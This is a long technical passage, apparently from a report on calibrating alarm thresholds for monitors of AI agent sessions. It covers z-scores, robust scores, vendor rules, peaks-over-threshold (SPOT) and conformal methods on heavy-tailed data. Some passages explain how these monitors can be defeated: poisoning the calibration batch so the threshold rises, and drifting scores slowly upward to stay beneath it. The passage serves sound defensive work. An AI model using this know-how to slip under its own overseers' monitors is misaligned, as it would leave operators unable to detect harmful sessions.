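Kepner, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing and Calibration of Large Scale Network Sensors*, considered the same problem for internet traffic after fitting heavy-tailed distributions to about two billion packets. They modelled a detector that applies a bell curve to such data. If the curve is right in only one of 20 size ranges, each twice as wide as the one before, the detector flags either almost everything or almost nothing. They assumed the one-in-20 figure rather than measuring it, but both outcomes match the failures above.

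### Bounds that hold for any distribution

Shewhart's original justification is still available to anyone who doesn't want to assume a shape. Chebyshev's inequality puts the share of values at least k standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, at no more than 1/k². Cantelli's inequality covers the upper side only, which is the side that matters for alarms:

P(X ≥ mean + k × standard deviation) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

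Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities both require a finite variance and the true mean and standard deviation, not estimates. At k = 3 standard deviations, their upper bounds on the share of values past the threshold are 11.1% and 10% respectively, while the actual share in the worked example is 1.45%.

To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 10,000, Cantelli's inequality requires k ≈ 100. This raises the threshold to 88, four times the correct 21.5, and the company gets one false alarm every 68 days instead of one a day. The alarm also misses every harmful session between 21.5 and 88. The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because some artificial distributions with only two possible values reach it exactly. Assuming that the distribution has a single peak improves Chebyshev's bound to 4/(9k²), which lowers k to about 67 and the threshold to 59, still nearly three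 times the correct value.

### Three common repairs

**Median and median absolute deviation.** The usual cure for masking replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. The robust z-score is

0.6745 × (X − median)/MAD,

where the factor 0.6745 makes it agree with the ordinary z-score on a bell curve. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest an alarm above 3.5. In their ten numbers, the two outliers now score about 26. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) explains why this works: a single bad value can move the mean as far as it likes, while the median tolerates up to half the data being bad.

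On a heavy tail, using the median and MAD makes the false alarms worse. In the worked example the median is 1.26 and the MAD is 0.19, so the 3.5 rule puts the threshold at 2.27. About 8.6% of harmless sessions exceed that, or 860 a day, six times as many as with the ordinary z-score. The MAD measures spread in the crowded middle of the data and does not reflect how far the tail extends. A similar weakness contributed to the false alarms that Bridges and colleagues saw on office traffic. Oracle's *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)* also warns that the rule can be too aggressive. Choosing a different factor for a different distribution rescales every score, but the operator still has to decide how large a score should raise an alarm. In the worked example, that score is about 71.

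The MAD also fails on rare actions. If more than half of the sessions never use a particular tool, the median and MAD of that tool's count are both zero, and any session that does use it has an infinite score. One remedy is to set a minimum for the denominator. *The Value of Summary Statistics for Anomaly Detection in Temporally-Evolving Networks* (Kodali, Sengupta and colleagues, 2019) tested a network-monitoring statistic that never divides by less than one.

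Taking logarithms before computing the z-score shrinks the extremes, so the stuck agent that scored 1,000 now shifts the threshold by only a few per cent. If the scores are lognormal, their logarithms follow a bell curve and k = 3.72 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If the scores follow a power law, their logarithms have an exponential tail, which is still heavier than a bell curve's. In the worked example, k = 3.72 on the logarithms gives 89 false alarms a day, hardly better than the 95 without them, and the correct k is 8.2. The right k therefore depends on which kind of tail the data have, which a company with 10,000 sessions can't easily determine. Scores of zero also need a workaround, because zero has no logarithm.

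The operator can also skip the formula and set τ at an empirical percentile of the harmless scores, the value that only a share α of them exceed. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) does this for login monitoring, setting α to the number of alerts the team can review in a day divided by the number of units scored. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution and still works when the variance is infinite.

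The company's 10,000 sessions are too few to locate a 1-in-10,000 threshold this way. Cirfeta recommends more than 50,000 background segments, but at his rate of 0.005%, 50,000 segments would leave only two or three beyond the threshold. The company would need a million sessions, or 100 days of traffic, to get about 100 beyond the threshold and so reduce the error in the false-alarm rate to roughly 10%.

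Recording faults also matter because so few scores decide the threshold. In a later version of his software, Cirfeta (*DANTE*, 2026) found that missing data at file boundaries had distorted 169 of 10,429 scores. When the data was restored, 97 alarms became routine segments again.

### What vendors' rules do

Several companies that sell or publish monitoring software for agents document rules of this kind. None of the three below gives a false-alarm rate, so the figures that follow assume that harmless hourly counts have the same tail as the worked example.

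Boomi's *Detecting anomalies* describes a plain z-score rule. Boomi's Agent Control Tower flags a metric, such as the number of times an agent runs or the tokens it produces, when the value differs from its 30-day average by more than a set multiple of the standard deviation. Boomi doesn't publish the multiple. If it were 3, 30 days of heavy-tailed hourly counts for one metric on one agent would produce about ten false alarms, compared with about two under a bell curve (one high and one low). Boomi judges new agents on whatever data exist, so the small-sample limit could keep the rule from raising alarms if each new value is included in its own baseline.

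NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection* describes a rule based on a multiple of each agent's hourly average, without the standard deviation. The system raises an alert when an agent's tool calls in the current hour exceed three times that average, with higher severities above six and nine times. On the example's tail, 1.1% of harmless hours would exceed three times the average and 0.04% would exceed nine times. NabaOS halts the agent above nine times, so in a fleet of 100 agents running all day, false alarms would halt about one agent a day. A fixed ratio is also very sensitive for quiet agents. The documentation mentions no minimum count, so an agent that averages five calls a day would reach the top severity by making two calls in the same hour.

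SecureAuth's *Anomalies* comes closest to allowing for heavy tails. It uses the median and MAD to compare each hour's tool calls with the same hour on previous days, and sets the trigger at a score of 3.5 for people and 5 for agents because "agents run hotter". To raise an alarm, an hour must also contain at least 30 calls and exceed the subject's own 90th percentile. Severity rises at robust scores of 8, 20 and 40. Normally distributed data would almost never produce a score of 8, so the upper levels only make sense if the data are heavy-tailed. With the usual scaling and the example's tail, about one harmless hour in 2,100 would still score above 40. The rule then lowers the severity by one level if the value is below the subject's own past maximum. This is a crude percentile check that partly makes up for the MAD ignoring extreme values.

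### When a z-score is good enough

Donald Wheeler, a specialist in control charts, gave the best-known defence of the three-standard-deviation threshold in Quality Digest (2015). He argues that factory managers want to notice changes in a process and don't need an exact false-alarm rate, and that any distribution fitted to the data will depend mostly on a few extreme values. He says that no more than 1.9% of any mound-shaped distribution lies outside three standard deviations. The general bound for single-peaked distributions is higher, at 4.9%, but the worked example's 1.45% is within his limit. At a rate of 1.9%, a machine measured once an hour produces a false alarm about every two days, which a supervisor can tolerate, but 10,000 agent sessions a day produce 190 false alarms daily.

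A z-score is adequate when alarms are few or easy to handle and α can be a few per cent, or when the score's distribution is close to a bell curve. The daily total over thousands of independent sessions may be close to one if no single session can dominate it. Moderate skew causes a moderate rise in false alarms. In NIST's example of a count that averages 0.8, the chance of exceeding the upper limit is 0.9% instead of about 0.1%. In simulated communication networks, Kodali and colleagues found that one statistic's false-alarm rates were generally two to three times the bell-curve value for k between 2 and 4.

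At alarm rates near 5%, the choice of baseline can matter more than the formula. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) compared thresholds meant to flag about 5% of bus trips in a Brazilian city. A single 95th percentile for all trips flagged 5.7% on the worst day in the data, hardly more than usual, because its alarms went to lines that always scored badly. A z-score computed within each line flagged 29.3% of trips that day and 6.1% overall. An operator who can review one session in twenty would probably gain more from giving each type of agent its own baseline than from replacing the z-score.

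## How do peaks-over-threshold methods set an alarm?

At a target of one false alarm in 10,000 sessions, a z-score rule needs a multiplier that the company can't work out, and an empirical percentile needs about a million sessions. Peaks-over-threshold (POT) methods need far fewer sessions because they also use scores that are high but not extreme. The company picks an initial threshold u, well below the alarm threshold τ, and fits a curve to the amounts by which scores exceed u. It then uses the curve to estimate τ, the score that one session in 10,000 should exceed. In the worked example, about 200 of the 10,000 recorded sessions score above u = 3.68, while on average only one scores above the correct τ of 21.5.

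Peaks-over-threshold methods belong to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for estimating how often very large values occur. Engineers use this theory, for example, to decide how high a sea dike must be to hold back floods much larger than any on record.

### Why one curve fits many tails

POT rests on a theorem that James Pickands and, separately, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved in the mid-1970s. It concerns the excess, X − u, among scores above u. As u rises towards the largest possible score, or towards infinity if there is no largest, the excess takes on the same family of shapes for nearly every common distribution. In symbols, there is a positive scale σ(u) such that, for y > 0,

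P(X − u > σ(u) × y, given X > u) → (1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ),

and the right-hand side becomes e^(−y) when ξ = 0. For a high enough u, the excess therefore approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ gives a power law with exponent 1/ξ, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at u − σ/ξ.

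The theorem requires extreme values to grow in a regular way. Let b(t) be the score that one session in t exceeds. For some positive function a(t), the ratio (b(ty) − b(t))/a(t) must approach (y^ξ − 1)/ξ as t grows, or ln y when ξ = 0. For the scores exceeded by one session in 100, one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and so on, this means that the ratio of each increase to the one before must approach a constant. That constant is more than one for a heavy tail, one for an exponential tail and less than one for a bounded tail. Power laws, lognormals, exponentials and bell curves all meet the requirement. A tail heavier than every power law does not, and whole-number counts with many ties need separate treatment.

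This regularity lets the company estimate the tail beyond the largest recorded score. The 200 scores above 3.68 show how fast the tail thins, and if u is high enough, the same σ and ξ also describe the part of the tail where the company has no data.

The worked example is the best case for POT because the excesses of a pure power law follow the GPD exactly at every u. For other distributions the match is approximate and can improve slowly as u rises. A lognormal has ξ = 0 in the limit, but Belzile and Davison (2026) found in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that a GPD fitted to its top 1% still had ξ = 0.22. The fit is still useful, because with a million exceedances, a GPD fitted to the top 20% of a lognormal gave a 1-in-1,000 value within 3% of the truth, while fixing ξ at its limit of 0 gave about half the true value.

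### From the curve to a threshold

If N_u of n recorded scores exceed u, then N_u/n estimates the chance of passing u. Multiplying by the GPD gives the chance of passing any higher score x:

P(X > x) ≈ (N_u/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The company wants this chance to equal α at x = τ. Setting it equal to α, dividing by N_u/n and raising both sides to the power −ξ gives

1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ = (αn/N_u)^(−ξ),

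and solving for τ gives

τ = u + (σ/ξ) × [(αn/N_u)^(−ξ) − 1].

As ξ approaches 0, this becomes τ = u + σ × ln(N_u/(αn)).

In the worked example, the top 2% of n = 10,000 sessions score above u = 3.68, so N_u = 200. The true parameters are ξ = 1/3 and σ = 1.23. With α = 0.0001, αn/N_u is 1/200, so the bracketed term is 200^(1/3) − 1 = 4.85. Since σ/ξ is 3.68, τ = 3.68 + 3.68 × 4.85 ≈ 21.5, which is the correct threshold.

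The company has to estimate σ and ξ, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded excesses y_i most probable. A program maximises

−N_u ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ ln(1 + ξy_i/σ).

The statistician Scott Grimshaw reduced the search for ξ and σ to a search over one number, θ = ξ/σ. For any given θ, the best ξ is the average of ln(1 + θy_i).

A simpler alternative, the method of moments, calculates σ and ξ from the mean and variance of the excesses. It works poorly for heavy tails because its formula always gives a ξ below 0.5. The power law for tool calls in *TraceLab* has a ξ of about 0.9.

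### How much an error in ξ matters

The threshold depends strongly on ξ. The table keeps σ at 1.23 and changes only ξ.

| Estimated ξ | Threshold τ | Actual false alarms a day (target: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| 1/3 (correct) | 21.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 36.0 | 0.2 |

The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N_u, which is 0.09 for 200 exceedances. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.5 are both less than two standard errors from the true value, so either could easily occur. An estimate of 0.2 would give nearly three times the intended number of false alarms. An estimate of 0.5 would give about a fifth of the intended number, and the monitor would miss every harmful session that scores between 21.5 and 36.

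Holding σ fixed exaggerates the spread somewhat, because a fit that underestimates ξ tends to overestimate σ. With both errors included, roughly 90% of records would give a τ between 15 and 31, or between three false alarms a day and one every three days. That range is much narrower than the 15 to 58 for the highest recorded score, but the company still can't rely on getting the rate it asked for.

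Errors in the estimated threshold grow as a lower α moves it further beyond the data. At α = 1 in 100,000, the correct threshold is 46, but 90% of records would give a threshold between about 25 and 91. Within that range, the false-alarm rate could be about seven times too high or too low.

### Choosing the initial threshold

The quickest way to reduce the error in ξ is to lower u, which includes more sessions. This has no downside in the worked example, but in real data a low u brings in ordinary sessions that are unrelated to the tail and distort the fitted curve. Setting u too high leaves too few exceedances for a reliable fit.

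Analysts traditionally choose u by eye, using two plots. On the mean-excess plot, they look for the value of u above which the line is roughly straight. For the parameter-stability plot, they fit the GPD at many values of u and plot each estimate of ξ with its error bar. If the GPD holds above one value of u, it also holds above every higher one, with the same ξ and a scale that grows by ξ for each unit that u rises. Analysts therefore choose the lowest u above which the estimates of ξ stay level, within their error bars.

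These plots are often hard to read because neighbouring estimates share most of their data and the error bars widen as u rises. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) gives the example of 154 measurements from the River Nidd in England, where the estimate of ξ is near 0.5 (a very heavy tail) at low values of u and near −0.5 (a bounded tail) at high ones.

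Murphy and colleagues automate the choice of u. For each candidate u, their method resamples the exceedances many times, fits a GPD to each resample and measures the average gap between the resample's quantiles and those of the fitted curve. It picks the u with the smallest average gap. They also show that the usual confidence intervals, which treat the chosen u as known, contain the true value much less often than they should. Choosing u again for each resample of the data largely corrects this, so an operator who reports a margin of error on τ should do the same.

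Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing u and found that none was best overall. In simulations with 2,000 values and a target of 1 in 1,000, the u that gave the most accurate estimate usually lay between the 87th and 90th percentiles, which leaves 200 to 260 exceedances. They also advise against using the same percentage for every sample size. The share of data used should shrink as the sample grows, but should always include at least about 20 exceedances.

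The choice of u may matter less than the choice of fitting method. Belzile and Davison applied 14 selection procedures for GPD fits to summer rainfall in Padua, Italy. The selected values of u ranged from 14 to 53 millimetres and left between 663 and 34 exceedances, but every estimate of the 100-year rainfall fell between 107 and 125 millimetres. A second group of procedures, mostly built on the Hill estimate, gave estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres. The Hill estimate is useful for diagnosing a heavy tail, but an operator setting an alarm would do better to fit the full GPD.

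### SPOT: refitting the tail as data arrive

A company could run this procedure once on a stored record. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) turns it into the algorithm SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold), which updates τ as new scores come in.

1. SPOT collects a first batch of about 1,000 scores and sets u at a high percentile, typically the 98th. From then on u stays fixed.
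2. It fits a GPD to the 20 or so excesses in the batch and computes τ.
3. If a new score is above τ, SPOT raises an alarm. The score does not enter the fit or the counts.
4. If a new score is above u but not above τ, SPOT raises no alarm. It adds the excess to its list, increases both N_u and n by one, refits the GPD and recomputes τ.
5. If a new score is at or below u, SPOT only increases n by one.

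SPOT stores only the excesses, and it processed more than 1,000 values a second on a laptop. Siffer and colleagues tested its accuracy on simulated Gaussian data with α = 0.001. After 15,000 values, the error in τ was small and about the same for initial batches of 300 to 5,000 values. Early thresholds would be much less reliable on a heavy tail. With 20 exceedances and a true ξ of 1/3, the standard error of the estimated ξ is 0.3, nearly as large as ξ.

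Step 3 prevents an obvious attack from raising the threshold, but it also removes the largest harmless scores, so the fitted tail is too light. On the worked example's tail, SPOT would eventually settle near τ = 16 and raise about 2.5 false alarms a day instead of one. If reviewers check every alarm, the operator can correct this by adding the scores of false alarms back into the fit.

### DSPOT: following a moving baseline

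SPOT assumes that scores are independent and that their distribution never changes. Siffer and colleagues relaxed the second assumption in DSPOT, where the D stands for drift. DSPOT subtracts the average of the last d scores that did not raise an alarm from each new score, then applies SPOT to the differences. If an agent's activity rises gradually during the morning, the threshold rises with it.

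DSPOT adjusts for a shift in the average but responds slowly to a change in the tail, because it keeps every past excess. In satellite measurements of a magnetic field, upward peaks were common for the first 8,000 minutes and then became rare, but the upper threshold stayed high for the rest of the record. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent excesses, though this leaves fewer values to fit.

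Subtracting an average does not always help. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-Tailed Time Series* (Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet, 2021) compared the tail probabilities that each method predicted with the observed ones. On artificial waves with heavy-tailed noise, the average error was 0.90 percentage points for SPOT and 0.57 for DSPOT. On counts of Twitter posts that mentioned a company's shares, where both the average and the spread changed over time, the error was 0.96 for SPOT and 1.08 for DSPOT. A neural network that let the tail vary reduced the error to 0.42.

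### The network-attack test and netspot

The main security test in the 2017 paper used MAWI, a public archive that records 15 minutes of internet traffic a day. A separate project, MAWILab, labels the attacks in it. Siffer and colleagues looked for network scans, in which an attacker sends many SYN packets (requests to open a connection) to find machines that respond. They scored each 50-millisecond window by the share of its packets that were SYN packets. They calibrated SPOT on the last 1,000 windows (50 seconds) of the 17 August 2012 recording and ran it on the next day's recording with α = 0.0001.

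Each SPOT alarm flagged every flow (the packets that make up one connection) in its window. This caught 86% of the attack flows and wrongly flagged under 4% of the harmless ones. The 4% doesn't show whether SPOT met its target false-alarm rate, α, because α applies to windows and 4% is a share of flows. A 15-minute recording has 18,000 windows, so the target allowed about two false alarms per recording if nearly all of the windows were harmless.

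Setting the threshold was also easy in this test. Any α between 0.00001 and 0.001 gave a high detection rate with few false positives, so most attack windows must have scored far above the harmless ones. The score was a share, which can never exceed 1, so it could not have a heavy tail. The result shows that SPOT can find scans in real traffic, but it gives little evidence of how SPOT would perform on scores such as the total data an agent sends out.

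Three years later, Siffer, Termier and colleagues (2020) built an intrusion detector around SPOT, described in *Netspot*. It monitors statistics of network traffic, has few settings and runs as fast as detectors that match known attack patterns. They designed it as one module of a larger monitoring system and did not expect it to catch every attack. According to the project's page, *Intrusion Detection System*, it will miss some attacks of previously unknown kinds. An agent monitor could use POT in the same way, to check a few simple totals alongside other detectors.

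SPOT is still used as the last step of more complex detectors. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso, 2026) uses a neural network to score readings from servers and a water-treatment plant, then uses SPOT to set the threshold. It also includes a multiplier for adjusting the threshold by hand, but the experiments keep it at 1. With any other value, α would no longer be the intended false-alarm rate. On the worked example's tail, raising τ by half would cut false alarms by a factor of 3.4.

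### What can break the fit

SPOT calibrates on an unlabelled first batch, so it treats any attack in that batch as normal behaviour. If an otherwise typical record of 10,000 sessions contains one harmful session that scores 100, the fitted ξ rises from 0.33 to about 0.44 and τ from 21.5 to about 29. Five such sessions raise τ to about 68. Ten raise it to about 166, and the monitor would miss all ten if they happened again. Only the 200 or so sessions above u affect σ and ξ, so reviewers can check all of them before the fit.

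An attacker can also raise the threshold slowly after calibration by keeping each score between u and τ. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (Nguyen, El Malki and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard against this in a detector for floods of connection requests at a mobile-phone base station. The detector recomputes τ from three minutes of traffic but leaves out the latest 30 seconds, so an attack that builds up within that time can't influence the threshold it is tested against. Agent attacks can last for days, so they would require a much longer gap.

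With u at the 98th percentile, three minutes of per-second counts leave only about four excesses to fit, far below Belzile and Davison's minimum of 20. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues' detector achieved 95.7% precision with a POT threshold on the number of requests, compared with 72.6% for a three-standard-deviation rule. Both methods caught every simulated event.

Part of that advantage probably comes from the set-up. The POT threshold followed the current traffic, while the three-standard-deviation rule used fixed values from an earlier day. The base station also recorded only 15-minute totals, so Nguyen and colleagues generated the counts for each second from a Poisson distribution cut off at twice its average. Those counts have no heavy tail, and a poor estimate of ξ does much less harm when large harmless values can't occur.

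The shape parameter ξ is harder to estimate from agent data. The top 2% of sessions in *TraceLab* is only 85 sessions, so with ξ near 0.9 the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.2. Belzile and Davison found in simulations that maximum-likelihood fits become less accurate once ξ reaches 0.5. They consider such tails rare in most applications but name network data as an exception.

**Mixed populations.** Siffer and colleagues designed SPOT for data with a single peak, but agent traffic often combines several kinds of session. Whether that matters depends on u. In the mixture fitted to *TraceLab*, only sessions of the long, exponential type exceed 176 calls. With u at least 176, a POT fit should give ξ close to 0 and τ near the correct 4,000 calls. With a lower u, the many short sessions would make the tail look heavier than it is and push τ too high.

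With POT, the company can therefore distinguish the mixture from the power law, where ξ is about 0.9, without choosing between them in advance. The lognormal is harder to distinguish from the power law because its local ξ is about 0.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.6 at the 99th. With a dataset of this size, the company could easily confuse it with the power law, whose threshold is four times as high.

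No choice of u can account for a group of sessions that is missing from the record. Suppose one session in 20,000 is a legitimate yearly archive job that always scores above τ. A record of 10,000 sessions has a 61% chance of containing none of these jobs. At 10,000 sessions a day, they would add a false alarm every two days on average, and the company could not foresee this from the fit. Operators who know about such jobs can set a separate threshold for them.

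### An operating point, not a guarantee

The actual false-alarm rate of a POT threshold also depends on the choice of u, the quality of the fit, the errors in σ and ξ, dependence between observations, and changes between calibration and use. Siffer and colleagues wrote that their approach provides thresholds with "strong statistical guarantees", but the theorem guarantees a limit as u rises, not the false-alarm rate of a curve fitted to 200 excesses. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026), discussing monitors for safety-critical machinery, calls a POT threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee".

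They recommend a series of checks:

- Choose u with the mean-excess and stability plots, and see how much τ changes when u does.
- Carry the uncertainty in σ and ξ through to τ, and report a range.
- Where large values come in clusters, group them or use a method that allows for the dependence.
- Test the final threshold once, on data that played no part in setting it, and report the false-alarm rate with a margin of error.
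- Repeat the test under different operating conditions, and recalibrate or switch to a more cautious fallback if the fit is unstable.

They also warn against a common shortcut, which is to check the fitted curve with a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same data used to fit it. The test assumes the curve was not fitted to those data, so it passes poor fits too easily.

Spotorno and colleagues propose these checks but don't try them on data. The test on fresh data is the most informative, but it needs many more sessions than the fit. If the true false alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, another 10,000 sessions would produce one false alarm on average. If the rate is three times higher, they would produce three, and chance could easily explain that difference. Over 100,000 sessions, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, which are hard to confuse. The company in the example could therefore set its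 threshold after one day of traffic, but it would need about ten more days, with reviewers checking every alarm, to find out whether the threshold was right.

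## What do conformal methods guarantee, and how much clean data do they need?

Conformal methods set τ from the ranks of past scores. They limit the average false-alarm rate for any distribution of harmless scores, however heavy its tail. A POT threshold has no such guarantee because it depends on a fitted curve. However, conformal methods need more harmless sessions than POT does, and they can't place a threshold above the highest recorded score.

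### Setting the threshold by rank

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction to attach reliable error rates to any model's output. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes a version for detecting outliers. It uses the split conformal method, in which the operator builds the score on one part of the data and sets the threshold on another part, the calibration set.

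1. Build the score and freeze it.
2. Score n harmless sessions that played no part in building it.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set τ to the score ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Raise an alarm when a new session scores above τ.

The company in the worked example has n = 10,000 and α = 1 in 10,000. The rank is 10,001 × 0.9999 rounded up, which is 10,000, so τ is the highest score on record.

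This is nearly the same as an empirical percentile, but the small correction matters this far out in the tail. With 10,000 recorded sessions, the percentile rule sets the threshold at the second-highest score, which only one of those sessions exceeds. On average, 2 in 10,001 new sessions score above that threshold, so the company would get about twice as many false alarms as it asked for.

### Why the rule works for any tail

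The n calibration sessions and one new harmless session are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent sessions from the same distribution meet this condition.

In the sorted list of all n+1 scores, the new score is then equally likely to hold any place. Let k be the rank from step 4. The new session triggers an alarm only if it beats at least k calibration scores, which puts it in one of the top n+1−k places. The chance of that is

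(n+1−k)/(n+1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (n+1)(1−α). The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even if the variance is infinite or the data mix several populations.

Conformal guarantees still assume exchangeability, and a new agent can break that assumption completely. *agentnorm* is a Python package that monitors how agents behave. In its developers' test, detectors fitted on one group of agents flagged every harmless run by a new agent, because the fitting data included none of the tools that agent used. Weighted and adaptive versions of conformal prediction relax the assumption for behaviour that changes over time.

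The score must also be fixed before calibration. The company's score gives extra weight to unfamiliar addresses, so its list of familiar addresses has to come from earlier sessions. If the company compiles the list from the calibration sessions themselves, those sessions will look more familiar than new ones, and new sessions will trigger too many alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents nonconform, a software library that carries out these steps, and warns that several popular detectors are incompatible with it because their scoring keeps changing after training.

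The calibration set also has to be clean. If one of the 10,000 sessions is harmful and scores 100, τ rises to at least 100. The same session raised the POT threshold only from 21.5 to about 29. With τ that high, false alarms stay within the limit, but the monitor misses nearly every harmful session. Reviewers can prevent this by checking the few highest-scoring sessions before calibration and removing only the harmful ones. Removing high-scoring harmless sessions would lower τ and break the guarantee.

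### The conformal p-value has a floor

The same comparison gives a measure of how unusual a single session is. The conformal p-value of a new score X is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above X) / (n+1).

If 4 of 9,999 calibration sessions scored at least as high as the new one, p is 5 in 10,000. Raising an alarm when p ≤ α is equivalent to following the five steps above. Like the p-values that Bridges and colleagues used, these p-values put different detectors on one scale, but they are calculated directly from the recorded scores, without a fitted probability model.

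The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), which a session gets when it scores higher than every calibration session. A target of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 harmless sessions. With fewer, the rank in step 4 is larger than n, so there is no threshold to set.

The floor also hides how extreme a session is. A session that sends out a thousand times as much data as any before it gets the same p-value as one that sends slightly more. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, accept this in return for making so few assumptions. They note that methods with an explicit probability model may detect more when the signals are strong but rare, which could well describe harmful agent sessions.

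### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. The company has only one, and the highest score varies widely between sets. In the worked example, using the highest score as the threshold gives one false alarm a day on average, but 5% of calibration sets give more than three.

For independent sessions without ties, the true false-alarm rate of a conformal threshold follows a Beta(ℓ, n+1−ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of calibration sessions, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (n+1)α rounded down. Its spread relative to its average is about 1/√(nα). Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 calibration units and a target of 1%, the true rate could still exceed 1.5%. The chance of this is about 3%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez,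 Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for engineering models, where calibration sets are often small.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. In their example, the target error rate is 10%, and with 1,000 points the true rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. For the same relative accuracy at a target rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would need a million sessions.

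A weaker but useful promise takes far fewer. Suppose the company sets τ to the highest of n independent scores and wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is no more than α. The rate can exceed α only if τ lies below the correct threshold, and for that to happen all n sessions must have scored below it. Each does so with probability 1−α, so the chance of failure is (1−α)^n. Keeping this at or below 5% requires

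n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1−α).

| Target false-alarm rate α | Sessions needed for the average guarantee | Sessions needed to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

Being 95% sure takes about three times as many sessions, and the threshold ends up higher than it needs to be. With 29,956 sessions in the worked example, the highest score has a median of about 35, above the correct 21.5. The company then gets one false alarm every three days on average instead of one a day.

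More data narrows that gap, because the company can set the threshold below the highest score and still be 95% sure. With 100,000 sessions, it can use the fifth-highest score, which gives half the target rate on average. With a million, it can use roughly the 84th-highest, which averages 84% of the target rate.

These figures apply to one α chosen in advance. An operator who wants to pick α later, or to use the p-values in other tests, needs a guarantee that covers every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues give several corrections that provide this by raising the p-values. At 95% confidence, their simplest exact correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/(n+1) to about 6/n, so a target of 1 in 10,000 requires about 60,000 sessions.

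### Count sessions, not log rows

The formula for 95% confidence requires independent units, and Gao points out that exchangeability alone is not enough. Calls from one session usually share a user, a task and a mistake, so a thousand of them give the company much less information than a thousand sessions do.

The company can solve this by running the five steps on each session's highest call score, which is the session score Gao uses. The false-alarm rate then applies to whole sessions with the usual mix of lengths. The monitor can still act mid-session, because the session's highest score exceeds τ as soon as any call's score does.

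This greatly shrinks the calibration set. The 432,510 tool calls in *TraceLab* come from only 4,265 sessions. Setting the threshold at the highest session score lets us certify a rate of only about 1 in 1,400 with 95% confidence, whereas 432,510 independent calls would be more than enough for a target of 1 in 10,000. Even the 1 in 1,400 figure assumes the sessions are independent, but they all come from 43 developers. In the worst case, where each developer's sessions are all alike, the data contain 43 independent units, too few to certify even a rate of 5%.

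### Ties

Many scores for agents are counts, so many sessions have the same score. The guarantees still hold when scores tie, as long as the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above τ.

Suppose 9,995 of 10,000 harmless sessions delete no files and the other five delete one file each. With a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rank in step 4 is 9,991 and τ is zero. An alarm that fires only when the number of deleted files exceeds τ flags about 0.05% of harmless sessions, half the target, but one that also fires when the number equals τ flags every session.

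Breaking ties at random raises the false-alarm rate to exactly the target, and researchers often do this when comparing methods. Here it would mean flagging a few randomly chosen sessions that deleted nothing, which would waste reviewers' time.

### When there are too few sessions

New agents start with no history, and small deployments may never collect 10,000 sessions. *agentnorm* prints a warning when there are too few past runs for the false-alarm target. Its example has 75 runs and a target of 0.2%, which is each detector's share when five split a 1% budget equally. It prints a warning that this target needs at least 500 runs, that the threshold will fall back to the highest observed score, and that false alarms will exceed the budget. Using the highest of 75 scores as the threshold gives an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 76, or 1.3%, more than six times the target. Even 500 runs only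 guarantee that the rate meets the target on average. Being 95% sure that a particular threshold meets it would take 1,497 runs.

The operator can **abstain** by leaving the detector off until enough sessions have come in. Gao did this on a benchmark of web tasks, where 23 independent harmless units were too few for a false-alarm target of 5% or even 10%. He reported the lack of false alarms as an abstention, since a monitor that never raises an alarm catches nothing. For a new version of an agent, *agentnorm* switches off only two of its five detectors. With those two off, it caught none of 1,000 planted bursts and extra calls in a test on artificial runs.

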